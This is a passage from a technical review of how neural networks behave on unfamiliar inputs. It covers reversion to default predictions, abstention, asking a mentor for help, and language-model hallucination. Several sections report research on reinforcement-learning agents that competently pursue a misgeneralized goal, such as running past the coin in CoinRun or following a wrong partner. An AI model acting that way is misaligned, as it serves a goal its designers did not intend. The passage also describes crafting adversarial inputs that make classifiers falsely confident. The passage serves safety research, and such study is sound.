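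$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_\theta(y\mid x_i)\,\big\|\,P_{\mathrm{OCS}}(y)\bigr)$$

Here $P_\theta(y\mid x_i)$ is the network's prediction for test input $x_i$, and $P_{\mathrm{OCS}}(y)$ is the constant prediction. With ten equally common classes, a completely certain prediction is a distance of 2.3 from the constant prediction, and one that gives a single class 72% and divides the rest evenly is a distance of about 1.1. A classifier that averages 72% confidence on unfamiliar pictures can therefore have moved about halfway to the constant prediction, so Hendrycks and Gimpel's high averages are compatible with reversion.

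Across the datasets, losses and architectures, test sets with higher OOD scores clearly tended to have outputs closer to the OCS, though many outputs stayed well short of it. Kang and colleagues repeated each measurement over five training runs. They warn that the distances are comparable only when the test sets have about the same mix of labels.

The evidence from text is weaker. To make the shift in the Amazon data larger, the researchers kept only the new customers' reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, averaged 80% confidence on the ordinary test pictures it misclassified. Keeping only errors would probably bring the predictions closer to the constant prediction even if the new customers wrote just like the old ones.

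### Whether the outputs simply shrink

The classifiers' results may have a simpler explanation, which is that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller values throughout the network. Logits near zero give every class about the same probability. When the classes are equally common, those probabilities are also the optimal constant solution (OCS), so experiments with balanced classes can't distinguish reversion to the OCS from shrinking values.

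Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a bell curve by outputting its mean and standard deviation. The predicted standard deviation rose as the researchers rotated images of digits or added noise to photographs, approaching the wide curve that is the best prediction for someone who can't see the input. If every output had shrunk toward zero, the standard deviation would have fallen and the networks would have looked more certain.

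This argument depends on the form of the output. Many networks produce the logarithm of the variance instead, which is negative when the variance is below 1. Shrinking a negative logarithm toward zero would raise the variance, so the test would prove nothing for such a network.

The reward-predicting networks provide a second check that avoids this difficulty. For a clear photograph of a car, the correct predictions are 1 for "car" and −4 for each of the other nine classes. As the noise increased, the predictions for all ten classes approached −3.5, their average reward in training, whereas they would have approached zero if the outputs had only shrunk.

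### How the input's signal fades

Kang and colleagues explain reversion by what happens between the layers. A layer receives a list of numbers $\phi$, its features, multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$, adds a list of constants $b$, the biases, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ such as ReLU:

$$\sigma(W\phi+b)$$

Only $W\phi$ carries information about the input, because the biases are the same for every input. The researchers measured three things in a small digit classifier and a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier.

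1. Unfamiliar features align less well with the weights. After training, a weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions in the space of possible features, and features from training images lie mostly along them. The share of the features' size in those directions fell as the researchers rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs.

2. The signal becomes weaker as a result. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two features. The feature lists (3, 0.4) and (1, 2.86) have the same length, but the layer passes on a signal of 3 for one and 1 for the other. In the later layers of the real networks, $W\phi$ became smaller as the inputs became less familiar, and the effect grew with depth. If each of five layers passed on 60% as much signal as it does for familiar inputs, only about 8% would remain at the end.

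3. The biases then determine most of the output. To see what they produce alone, the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero and ran the remaining layers. The result was close to the OCS, both for classifiers and for reward-predicting networks.

The last finding is the most surprising, since nothing obvious forces the biases to produce the best constant. Consider a final layer that predicts a number by multiplying its features by weights $w$ and adding a bias $b$. The bias that minimises squared error is

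$$b=\bar y-w\cdot\bar\phi$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label and $\bar\phi$ is the average of the features. With no signal at all, this layer would output $b$, which equals the average label only if $w\cdot\bar\phi$ happens to be zero. Training doesn't guarantee this, so the third step rests on measurement.

The same pattern appeared in a larger, 50-layer classifier of everyday objects when it was given sketches and artistic renditions. It also appeared in digit and CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. Rocha and colleagues attribute this reversion to a combination of softmax, normalisation and high-dimensional inputs. Softmax and normalisation may strengthen the effect, but neither is necessary, because networks without normalisation also reverted, as did reward-predicting networks, whose outputs don't pass through softmax.

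High dimension remains a plausible part of the explanation. Ziomek and colleagues proved that networks without layer normalisation produce unlimited outputs for certain training sets, in which all the inputs point in broadly similar directions. They note that in very high dimensions most pairs of training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, which makes such sets very unlikely.

### What the theorem assumes and shows

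Kang and colleagues also analysed an idealised network mathematically. It has $L$ layers of ReLU units and no biases, which makes it homogeneous, meaning that doubling all the weights multiplies the output by a fixed factor. It sorts inputs of length at most 1 into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Training proceeds in infinitely small steps on a loss that falls exponentially as the output moves toward the correct label. The output for every training example must also be on the correct side of zero by at least a margin $\gamma$.

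Familiar inputs must produce substantial features in every layer, because later layers couldn't amplify tiny features enough to reach the margin $\gamma$. With enough training data, the average size of the features is at least about $\gamma/C_0$, where $C_0$ is an upper bound on how much all the layers together can amplify a signal.

The main theorem concerns unfamiliar inputs. If a smaller network could fit the data, training a deeper and wider one leads to weight matrices that each respond mainly to a single direction. Suppose that at some layer the unfamiliar inputs' features have an average size of at most $\epsilon$ along this direction. The average size of the output is then at most about

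$$C_0\left(\epsilon+C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

where $C_2$ is another constant. The inequality is weaker than it looks. For a fixed $C_2$, the second term in the brackets approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, so the limit approaches $C_0(\epsilon+1)$. Since the inputs have a length of at most 1 and the layers can't amplify them by more than $C_0$, the output could never exceed $C_0$ anyway.

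An intermediate step in the proof is more useful. It shows that the part of each weight matrix outside its main direction, relative to the part along it, is at most

$$\sqrt{c^{2/L}\,\frac{L+1}{L}-1}$$

for some constant $c$. This does shrink to zero as layers are added. With $c=10$, it is 0.86 for ten layers and 0.24 for a hundred. Features that miss the main direction would then leave little signal in a very deep network, as the researchers intended to show. The step assumes that training finds the smallest weights that achieve the margin, while the known theory of such training guarantees only a weaker kind of solution.

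Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs miss the main direction because training never adjusts the weights to such inputs. The theorem also doesn't prove this, but their measurements support it for rotation and noise.

A separate result covers the same network with one bias added at the end. The sign of this bias depends only on the margin points, the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If their labels have the same mix as the whole training set, the bias favours the same class as the OCS. But the two mixes can differ. For example, if 900 of 1,000 training examples belong to one class but the ten margin points are split five and five, the labels of the margin points add up to zero, and the result doesn't imply that the bias favours the common class.

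### Unfamiliar inputs that strengthen the signal

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to reversion. The first is adversarial images of digits, which they made by calculating how each pixel affects the loss and shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. These images had a higher OOD score than ordinary test digits, but the network's outputs were further from the OCS and the features were larger in every layer. The researchers suggest that shifting the pixels this way aligns the images more closely with the weights, which would reverse the first step of their mechanism.

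The second exception came from impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, rather than from a deliberate attack. When the researchers blurred pictures of faces, the predictions of an age-estimating network moved toward the OCS and the size of the network's features fell. When they added impulse noise, the predictions moved away from the OCS, the size of the features rose, and so did the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, in which case the noise would have added to the evidence it used to recognise old age.

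Blur and impulse noise both make a face less familiar, so the degree of unfamiliarity can't determine which way the output moves. The direction probably depends on whether the change removes the features the network relies on or creates more of them.

Hein and colleagues measured average softmax confidence on a wider range of inputs. They trained separate networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100. They tested each network on other image collections, smoothed random noise, and adversarial noise (noise images altered to raise the network's confidence).

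| Training data | Familiar test images | Other image collections | Noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

Average confidence was lower on every collection of unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had found. However, the CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise than on photographs from any of the other four collections, although noise looks much stranger to a person. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar test images would also accept 82% of the noise.

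### How the proof and the measurements fit together

A simple example shows how one network can revert to its default on some unfamiliar inputs and become certain on others. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and 80% of the training labels belong to the majority class. Let $r$ be the strength of the features that indicate the minority class, with $r=1$ for a clear picture of it. The majority logit minus the minority logit is

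$$1.386-6r$$

The constant 1.386 is ln(0.8/0.2), so with no features the classifier gives the majority class a probability of 80%, its share of the labels. At $r=1$ the gap is −4.6 and the majority class gets 1%, which is right for a clear picture of the minority class. Heavy blur might reduce $r$ to 0.1, where the gap is 0.79 and the majority class gets 69%, most of the way back to the base rate. Multiplying the input by ten raises $r$ to 10, where the gap is −58.6 and the minority class gets almost 100%.

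Both changes produce unfamiliar inputs, and the same formula applies to both. The inputs for which Kang and colleagues found reversion mostly lower $r$, while the theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns what happens as $r$ grows without limit. Even the idealised network in Kang and colleagues' theorem follows this formula, because it has no biases and doubling its input exactly doubles its output. Their theorem limits the length of the inputs, which keeps the outputs from growing without limit.

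The example also shows why falling confidence is an unreliable sign of distance from the training data. As $r$ falls from 1, confidence drops from 99% to a minimum of 50% at $r=0.23$, then rises to 80% as the features disappear. An alarm triggered by low confidence would be more likely to go off for a blurred picture near $r=0.23$ than for a blank one.

Hein and colleagues showed that scaling up the input makes real networks more confident, as predicted. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing number until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. These multipliers are small enough to matter for a network whose inputs have no fixed range.

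Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. In a related test, the researchers clipped the values to that range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

### Average inputs and inputs found by search

The table's columns for noise and adversarial noise describe the same networks. To make adversarial noise, Hein and colleagues started from a noise image and changed it in 200 small steps, each chosen to raise the network's highest probability. No pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result still looked like noise, but the average confidence of all four networks rose to 100%. Average confidence on ordinary noise measures how a network typically behaves, so it can miss high confidence on inputs chosen to produce it.

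Training on noise can lower a network's average confidence on noise without removing the cases of extreme confidence. Training a CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probability to every class on noise images lowered its average confidence on new noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible value for ten classes. However, the network was still 98.5% confident on adversarial noise. Testing it on millions of random noise images might well miss this overconfidence.

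A third network did better because, at each training step, the researchers searched near each noise image for the image the network classified most confidently, then taught it to assign equal probability to every class on that image. Its average confidence on adversarial noise was 11.2%, even though the search at test time was more thorough than the one in training. This caution did not carry over to clear pictures of unfamiliar things. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the network's average confidence was 76.4%, the same as the ordinary network's.

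An engineer who uses a network to score thousands of candidate designs and builds the one with the highest score is searching for extreme outputs, as an attacker might. Some of the high scores may be accurate, and others may be inflated by the network's errors. Average results on unfamiliar designs would be a poor guide to the one the engineer chooses.

### Clear photographs of unfamiliar things

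A sharp photograph of an unknown animal keeps the recognisable features that noise and blur remove. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) measured the size of the features just before the final layer in classifiers of everyday objects trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Photographs of things outside those classes often had larger features than ImageNet's own pictures, while noise and other simple artificial images tended to have smaller ones.

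This directly challenges the second step of Kang and colleagues' mechanism, in which the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens as it passes through the layers. Müller and Hein argue that earlier reports of smaller features came mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time. Kang and colleagues did test an ImageNet network, but on sketches and renditions of classes it had learned, so that result doesn't cover new classes.

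Large features don't necessarily lead to high confidence, because they may align poorly with the final layer's weights or support several classes about equally. In the two-class example, a picture of something new would change the coefficient of −6 as well as $r$, and the new coefficient could be positive, negative or close to zero. The evidence for reversion through fading features is therefore strongest for inputs that have lost their recognisable content. For clear pictures of new things, the output depends on which familiar features they contain.

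Measurements suggest that the features in an unfamiliar picture are often enough for a modern classifier to give a confident answer. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with four scores based on the logits, including softmax confidence. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet pictures, the scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average. They were about as good as guessing at distinguishing pictures of striped textures from ImageNet pictures.

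Better models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Müller and Hein tested classifiers on unfamiliar pictures resembling ImageNet's. At the same kind of threshold on softmax confidence, a small classifier without extra pretraining accepted 73% of these pictures as familiar, while a large one with extra pretraining accepted 48%.

Classifiers can have these error rates without being nearly certain about most unfamiliar pictures, because a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures has to be low enough to admit the ambiguous ones. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet pictures containing several objects produced much more uncertainty than the rest, because more than one label was correct. Uncertainty did little to separate these pictures from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 60%.

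Text classifiers can show the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested BART, a transformer trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In two unfamiliar collections of sentence pairs, more than 92% of the examples passed the threshold. One collection poses the same three-way task with different sentences, so BART's confidence there may have been justified. The other pairs questions with sentences that may or may not answer them, a task that BART's three labels don't fit.

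Training a classifier to spread its probability evenly across the classes when shown unrelated images can make it less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues did much the same with noise and found almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. Li and colleagues used photographs as the unrelated images. Their CIFAR-10 classifier became better at flagging most kinds of new object, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered pictures of the objects it had learned.

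## Experiments with networks that choose actions

A network's output affects nothing until some rule turns it into an action, and the choice of rule can decide whether reversion makes a system cautious. Kang and colleagues studied this with their abstention task, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 4 and abstaining earns 0. If a guess is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

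$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-4)=5p-4$$

Guessing breaks even at $p=0.8$, so naming a class is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. A blind guess among ten equally common classes has $p=0.1$, for which the formula gives the default prediction of −3.5.

### Predicting rewards and predicting labels

The researchers trained one network to predict the reward for every option, including abstaining, and chose the option with the highest predicted reward. They trained another network as an ordinary classifier on the same pictures.

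As noise hides the car in a photograph, the reward predictor's estimate for "car" falls from about 1 toward −3.5. Its estimate for abstaining stays near 0, which was the reward for abstaining on every training picture. Abstaining has the higher predicted reward once the estimate for "car" falls below 0. If that estimate fell linearly from 1 to −3.5, it would cross 0 after 22% of the distance, so partial reversion can be enough to change the action.

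The classifier's default gives abstaining no probability, so even after complete reversion it would still name a class.

The experiment used four image datasets, with changes such as added noise, clip art instead of product photographs, and new subtypes of familiar classes. Both networks earned about the same reward on familiar pictures. On less familiar ones, the reward predictor abstained more often and increased its lead over the classifier, which almost never abstained. The researchers also computed a near-ideal result by calibrating a classifier on the unfamiliar pictures themselves and choosing the best confidence threshold for abstaining. The reward predictor came much closer to this result than the ordinary classifier.

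The comparison is a little unfair to classifiers, because an engineer could program one to abstain whenever its softmax confidence is below 80%. Reversion would then make the classifier abstain too, if its confidence fell far enough. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on pictures of scenes, but its confidence on many individual pictures could still have been above 80%. Kang and colleagues present their method as an illustration and say that better ones probably exist.

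### When the average reward favours a risky action

Reversion leads to abstaining in this task because no class is common enough in the training data for always naming it to have a higher average reward than abstaining. If one class made up 90% of the labels, always naming it would have an average reward of $5\times0.9-4=0.5$, and the network would name that class by default. If the training data had scans of 99 healthy patients for every one with a tumour, the default predicted reward for answering "healthy" would be 0.95, so a network that reverted completely would never abstain.

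It also depends on where the rewards come from. Kang and colleagues give the default prediction for an action $a$ as its average reward over the training examples in which someone took it:

$$f^*_a=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i=a]}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in example $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$ is 1 if the action was $a$ and 0 otherwise. In the experiment, the training data included the reward for every possible answer to every picture, so most of the rewards for naming a given class were −4. Suppose the data had instead come from a skilled person who named classes correctly 95% of the time. The average reward for naming each class would be $5\times0.95-4=0.75$, which is better than abstaining. A network trained on this data would revert to guessing.

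Records of competent work often have this bias. An experienced administrator's log might show that nearly all deletions went well, because the administrator deleted only files that nobody needed. A network that learned the value of deleting from this log would rate deletion favourably by default, even though deleting an arbitrary file is dangerous.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The abstention task ends after one answer. Tasks with many steps pose an additional problem, and Kang and colleagues leave them to future work.

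In imitation learning, engineers train a network to copy an expert's recorded actions. Experts make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few situations that follow a mistake. A small error can take the network into a state the expert never visited, where its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it further away. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator's expected number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task.

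A simple worst case shows where the square comes from. Suppose the network errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in familiar states, and after the first error every later step is wrong. An error at step $t$ of $T$ spoils $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this is about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 20 in a 200-step task. If errors had no lasting effect, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. A network that always returned to familiar states within five steps would average at most 0.5 and 1 wrong steps.

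Reversion could make recovery harder. A network trained to imitate an expert defaults to the expert's average behaviour, which on a motorway is to steer almost straight ahead. If the car drifts toward the edge of the road and the view becomes unfamiliar, a network that reverts will keep going straight when it should steer back. Braking might be the cautious action, but it is rare in recordings of good motorway driving. Even a network that stopped by default could only limit the damage, because it would make its first mistake in a familiar state, where it would not revert.

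### Choosing the highest estimate

Many systems estimate the value of each available action, meaning the total reward that will follow from it, and take the action with the highest estimate. An estimate may be the highest because the action is good or because the estimate is too high. Suppose stopping is worth 0, and ten risky actions are each worth −1 but have independent estimation errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Each risky action has only a 16% chance of appearing better than stopping, but the chance that at least one does is 82%. With a hundred risky actions, that chance is practically 100%, so the system almost never stops.

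The problem is particularly serious in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed record of past actions. A common way to learn values is to adjust the estimate for an action toward the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If taking the maximum adds an average error of $b$ at every step, the errors can build up to $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. With $b=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total is 9.9. An agent that can experiment will eventually try an overrated action and correct the estimate, but a fixed record offers no such correction. Offline methods therefore often lower the estimates for actions that are rare in the record, or keep the policy close to the recorded ones.

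Choosing the action with the highest estimate would do little harm if the estimates for all unfamiliar actions reverted to a low average. If this is only a general tendency, it gives weak protection, because choosing the maximum favors the exceptions. Hein and colleagues' networks were less confident on ordinary noise than on familiar images, yet a search found noise that they classified with almost complete confidence. An agent that compares thousands of possible plans carries out a similar search, even without an attacker. Kang and colleagues' reward predictor had at most a few dozen options, and its training covered all of them, so this problem had little opportunity to appear in their experiment.

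### CoinRun

An agent can also act skilfully in an unfamiliar situation and still do the wrong thing. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the agent generally ran past the moved coin to the end of the level. It still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, so it wasn't erratic, but it wasn't cautious either, since it never stopped when the level looked different from those in training.

The agent's actions still depended on the obstacles, though not much on the coin. Moving right was probably its most common action in training, but an agent that had reverted to that default and stopped responding to the screen would soon have run into an enemy or fallen into a gap.

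Langosco and colleagues examined what the agent had learned to pursue instead of the coin. Its network had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

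In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered, so even a perfect learner couldn't have known which object to choose. The agent could have stopped because of this ambiguity, but it had never received a reward for stopping.

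An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that did the task wrongly, the agent followed it and received a large negative reward, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, which changed its input more drastically, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which was less harmful.

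More varied training can prevent the failure in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. Both changes require levels in which the coin and the wall are apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Engineers don't need to know the wrong goal in advance, but such levels must be available and the reward in them must be reliable.

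Predicting which goal an agent will learn is still difficult. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training agents in more than 100 ways and testing each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. According to the paper, researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages affects an agent's behaviour in such environments.

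### Asking for help

If engineers can't remove the ambiguity during training, they can let the agent ask for help when it arises. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on ordinary levels and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the ordinary agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins and let it request the expert's action at any step.

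Five of their rules for when to ask for help used the agent's action probabilities or logits. Under one rule, the agent asked for help when its highest probability fell below a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using the training levels, so the highest probability had fallen below the 20th-percentile threshold on 20% of training steps. On the levels with moved coins, the agent asked for help at very nearly the same rate as in training at each threshold. This suggests that moving the coin barely changed the agent's overall confidence, so there was little sign of reversion.

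All five rules did better than no help, but the agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent became uncertain only when the level failed to end as usual.

They next tried Deep-SVDD, a standard anomaly detector that learns what normal examples look like and scores new ones by how far they are from normal. It did better when given the agent's internal features than the raw screen, but neither version beat asking the expert for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking roughly matched the detector and clearly outperformed the five confidence rules, probably because it brought in the expert earlier in the level.

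To find out whether better timing was possible, the researchers trained two more policies to decide when to ask, using the test levels, which would be unrealistic in practice. Both did far better than any other rule. The one that received the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with a visible coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features probably don't represent the coin at all, in which case a detector that uses only those features couldn't detect that the coin was missing. Asking near ledges might just have been easier to learn, but their conclusion fits the finding that the coin's presence made no difference to Langosco and colleagues' critic.

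In a follow-up experiment described in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Czempin and colleagues (2026) changed the setup so that once the agent asked for help, the mentor kept control for the rest of the level. Two simple rules did best: asking when the highest action probability was below a threshold, and asking at random with a fixed probability at every step. Neither an ensemble nor Deep-SVDD did better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control.

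The rule based on the highest probability did worse than random asking in 2024, and it may have improved because the mentor now keeps control after a request. When the mentor supplied only single actions, a request at the far wall was of little use, because the agent could go straight back to pushing right. A mentor that keeps control can return to the coin. The other successful rule, random asking at every step, is essentially the baseline that did well in 2024. The longer a level lasts, the more likely this rule is to have requested help, and in unusually long levels the agent has often missed the coin.

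Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If touching the wall were fatal, an agent that waited a long time to ask for help would often ask too late. He describes the best methods as moderately successful.

The difficulty extends beyond CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when to take it back. The 19 test environments included mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The methods had no access to the expert or the test tasks during training. No method was consistently best, and all performed much worse than a policy trained directly on the test conditions.

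### Learning when to abstain without help

When an agent has nobody to ask, it can learn which actions are dangerous only by trying them, and a single trial may do permanent harm. Plaut gives the example of two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no method can do better than guessing, so any guarantee requires further assumptions.

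Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove such a guarantee for an agent that has already learned a policy and must decide, for each new input, whether to follow it or abstain. They make three main assumptions:

1. The agent can measure how unfamiliar an input is. Each input is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, and its distance from the origin measures its unfamiliarity. At the origin, following the policy has a positive expected reward.

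2. Abstaining is always safe and gives a reward of exactly 0.

3. The reward for following the policy changes smoothly. For two inputs a distance $d$ apart, it differs by at most $Ld$, where $L$ is a known constant.

The reward for following the policy can't exceed 1, but it can be arbitrarily negative. The agent observes this reward only when it follows the policy, so it learns nothing by abstaining. The inputs come independently from one fixed distribution.

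The algorithm never follows the policy at distances beyond about $\ln T$, where $T$ is the total number of steps. It divides the space within that distance into small cubes and keeps an average of the rewards received in each. It follows the policy in a cube until the average, even after a generous allowance for error, is below zero, and from then on it abstains there.

The researchers measure success by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with making the best choice at every step. The expected regret is at most of the order of

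$$(L+\sigma^2)(\ln T)^{n+1}\,T^{1-1/(n+2)}+\rho\,T$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\rho$ is the probability of an input at least $\ln T$ from the origin, which falls toward zero as $T$ grows. The first term is the cost of learning within the permitted region, and the second is the reward lost by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the sum grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per step eventually approaches zero.

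This can take a very long time. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the first term's contribution per step takes $2^{n+2}$ times as many steps, which is 8 times as many in one dimension and 4,096 times in ten. The guarantee therefore has almost no practical use for an input with thousands of dimensions, such as an image.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution can't always succeed. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$. Following the policy might earn 1 every time, or it might earn $1-LT$, and the agent can find out which only by trying it. An agent that tries it even once may lose $LT-1$, while one that never does may miss a total reward of $T$. Either way, the possible loss grows in proportion to $T$, so the average regret need not approach zero.

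The guarantee is also weaker than what people usually mean by safety. The agent makes mistakes inside the permitted region, and a single mistake can reduce the total reward by about $L\ln T$. With $L=1$ and $T=10{,}000$ steps, that is about 9 times the largest possible reward for one step. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because over a long enough period later rewards can make up for any fixed loss. Some real harms can't be offset this way, such as a patient's death during an operation by a surgical robot.

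A companion paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026), replaces the safe fallback with a mentor. The agent eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some errors are permanent. Like the earlier agent, this one must recognise when a state is unlike those it has seen before. This requires measuring similarity perfectly, which Plaut acknowledges is unrealistic.

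The choice of distance measure matters as much as the accuracy of the measurement. Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a doctor should respond differently to spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, so a suitable measure would have to place them far apart despite their similar size. Similarly, moving the coin in CoinRun changes only a few pixels, but it changes where the agent should go. A measure that suited the theorem would assign a large distance to that change, but neither Deep-SVDD nor the agent's own features did so.

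## Experiments on language models questioned beyond their knowledge

A language model can respond "I don't know" to a question, so questions about obscure facts are a simple test of whether it becomes cautious when it lacks knowledge. Such questions usually combine familiar wording with an unfamiliar fact. For example, a request for someone's date of birth has the same form whether the person is Albert Einstein or someone mentioned once in the training text.

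Developers train language models in two stages, and each stage can leave the model with a different default response to questions beyond its knowledge. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model that follows instructions. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives a numerical reward for each.

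### Defaults that come from unfamiliar examples

Three of the researchers who had measured reversion in image classifiers later looked for it in language models. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model's default comes from one part of its fine-tuning data. If the base model already has the relevant knowledge, fine-tuning can easily connect a question to its answer. If it doesn't, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what answers such questions usually have. The best output that ignores the content of the question is

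$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in D_{\mathrm{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$. This is the formula for the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best single output for a network that can't see its input, except that the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. The researchers call this output a blind guess.

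They decided which examples were unfamiliar by testing the base model, the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, before fine-tuning it. For MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in many subjects, a question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. For TriviaQA, which asks for short written answers, a question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong.

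In the first experiment, half of the MMLU fine-tuning questions were familiar and half were not. One model learned from data in which the target letters A, B, C and D were equally common in both halves. The second model's data differed only in the unfamiliar half, where the targets were 50% B and 50% C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

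The second model's default wasn't the OCS of its whole fine-tuning set. Across both halves, the targets were 12.5% A, 37.5% B, 37.5% C and 12.5% D, so a model that reverted to the overall average would have kept giving A and D a combined 25% probability. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier image results to pretraining. A network without pretraining has no prior knowledge that separates familiar training examples from unfamiliar ones, so its default reflects all its training examples.

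The second experiment used TriviaQA and three models. The first was fine-tuned on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For the second, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third, a control, saw the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. Examples of abstaining therefore made a model selectively cautious only when they were paired with questions unfamiliar to it.

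This response to ignorance is learned, unlike the fading signal in the image classifiers. The fine-tuning and test questions came from the same collections, so the model had many chances to learn how its internal state differs when it lacks an answer. Kang and colleagues deliberately left out prompts that differ in kind from the fine-tuning data, and they expect such prompts to produce nonsensical output. They also say their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions better than the many real ones that are partly familiar.

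### Rewards for guessing and for abstaining

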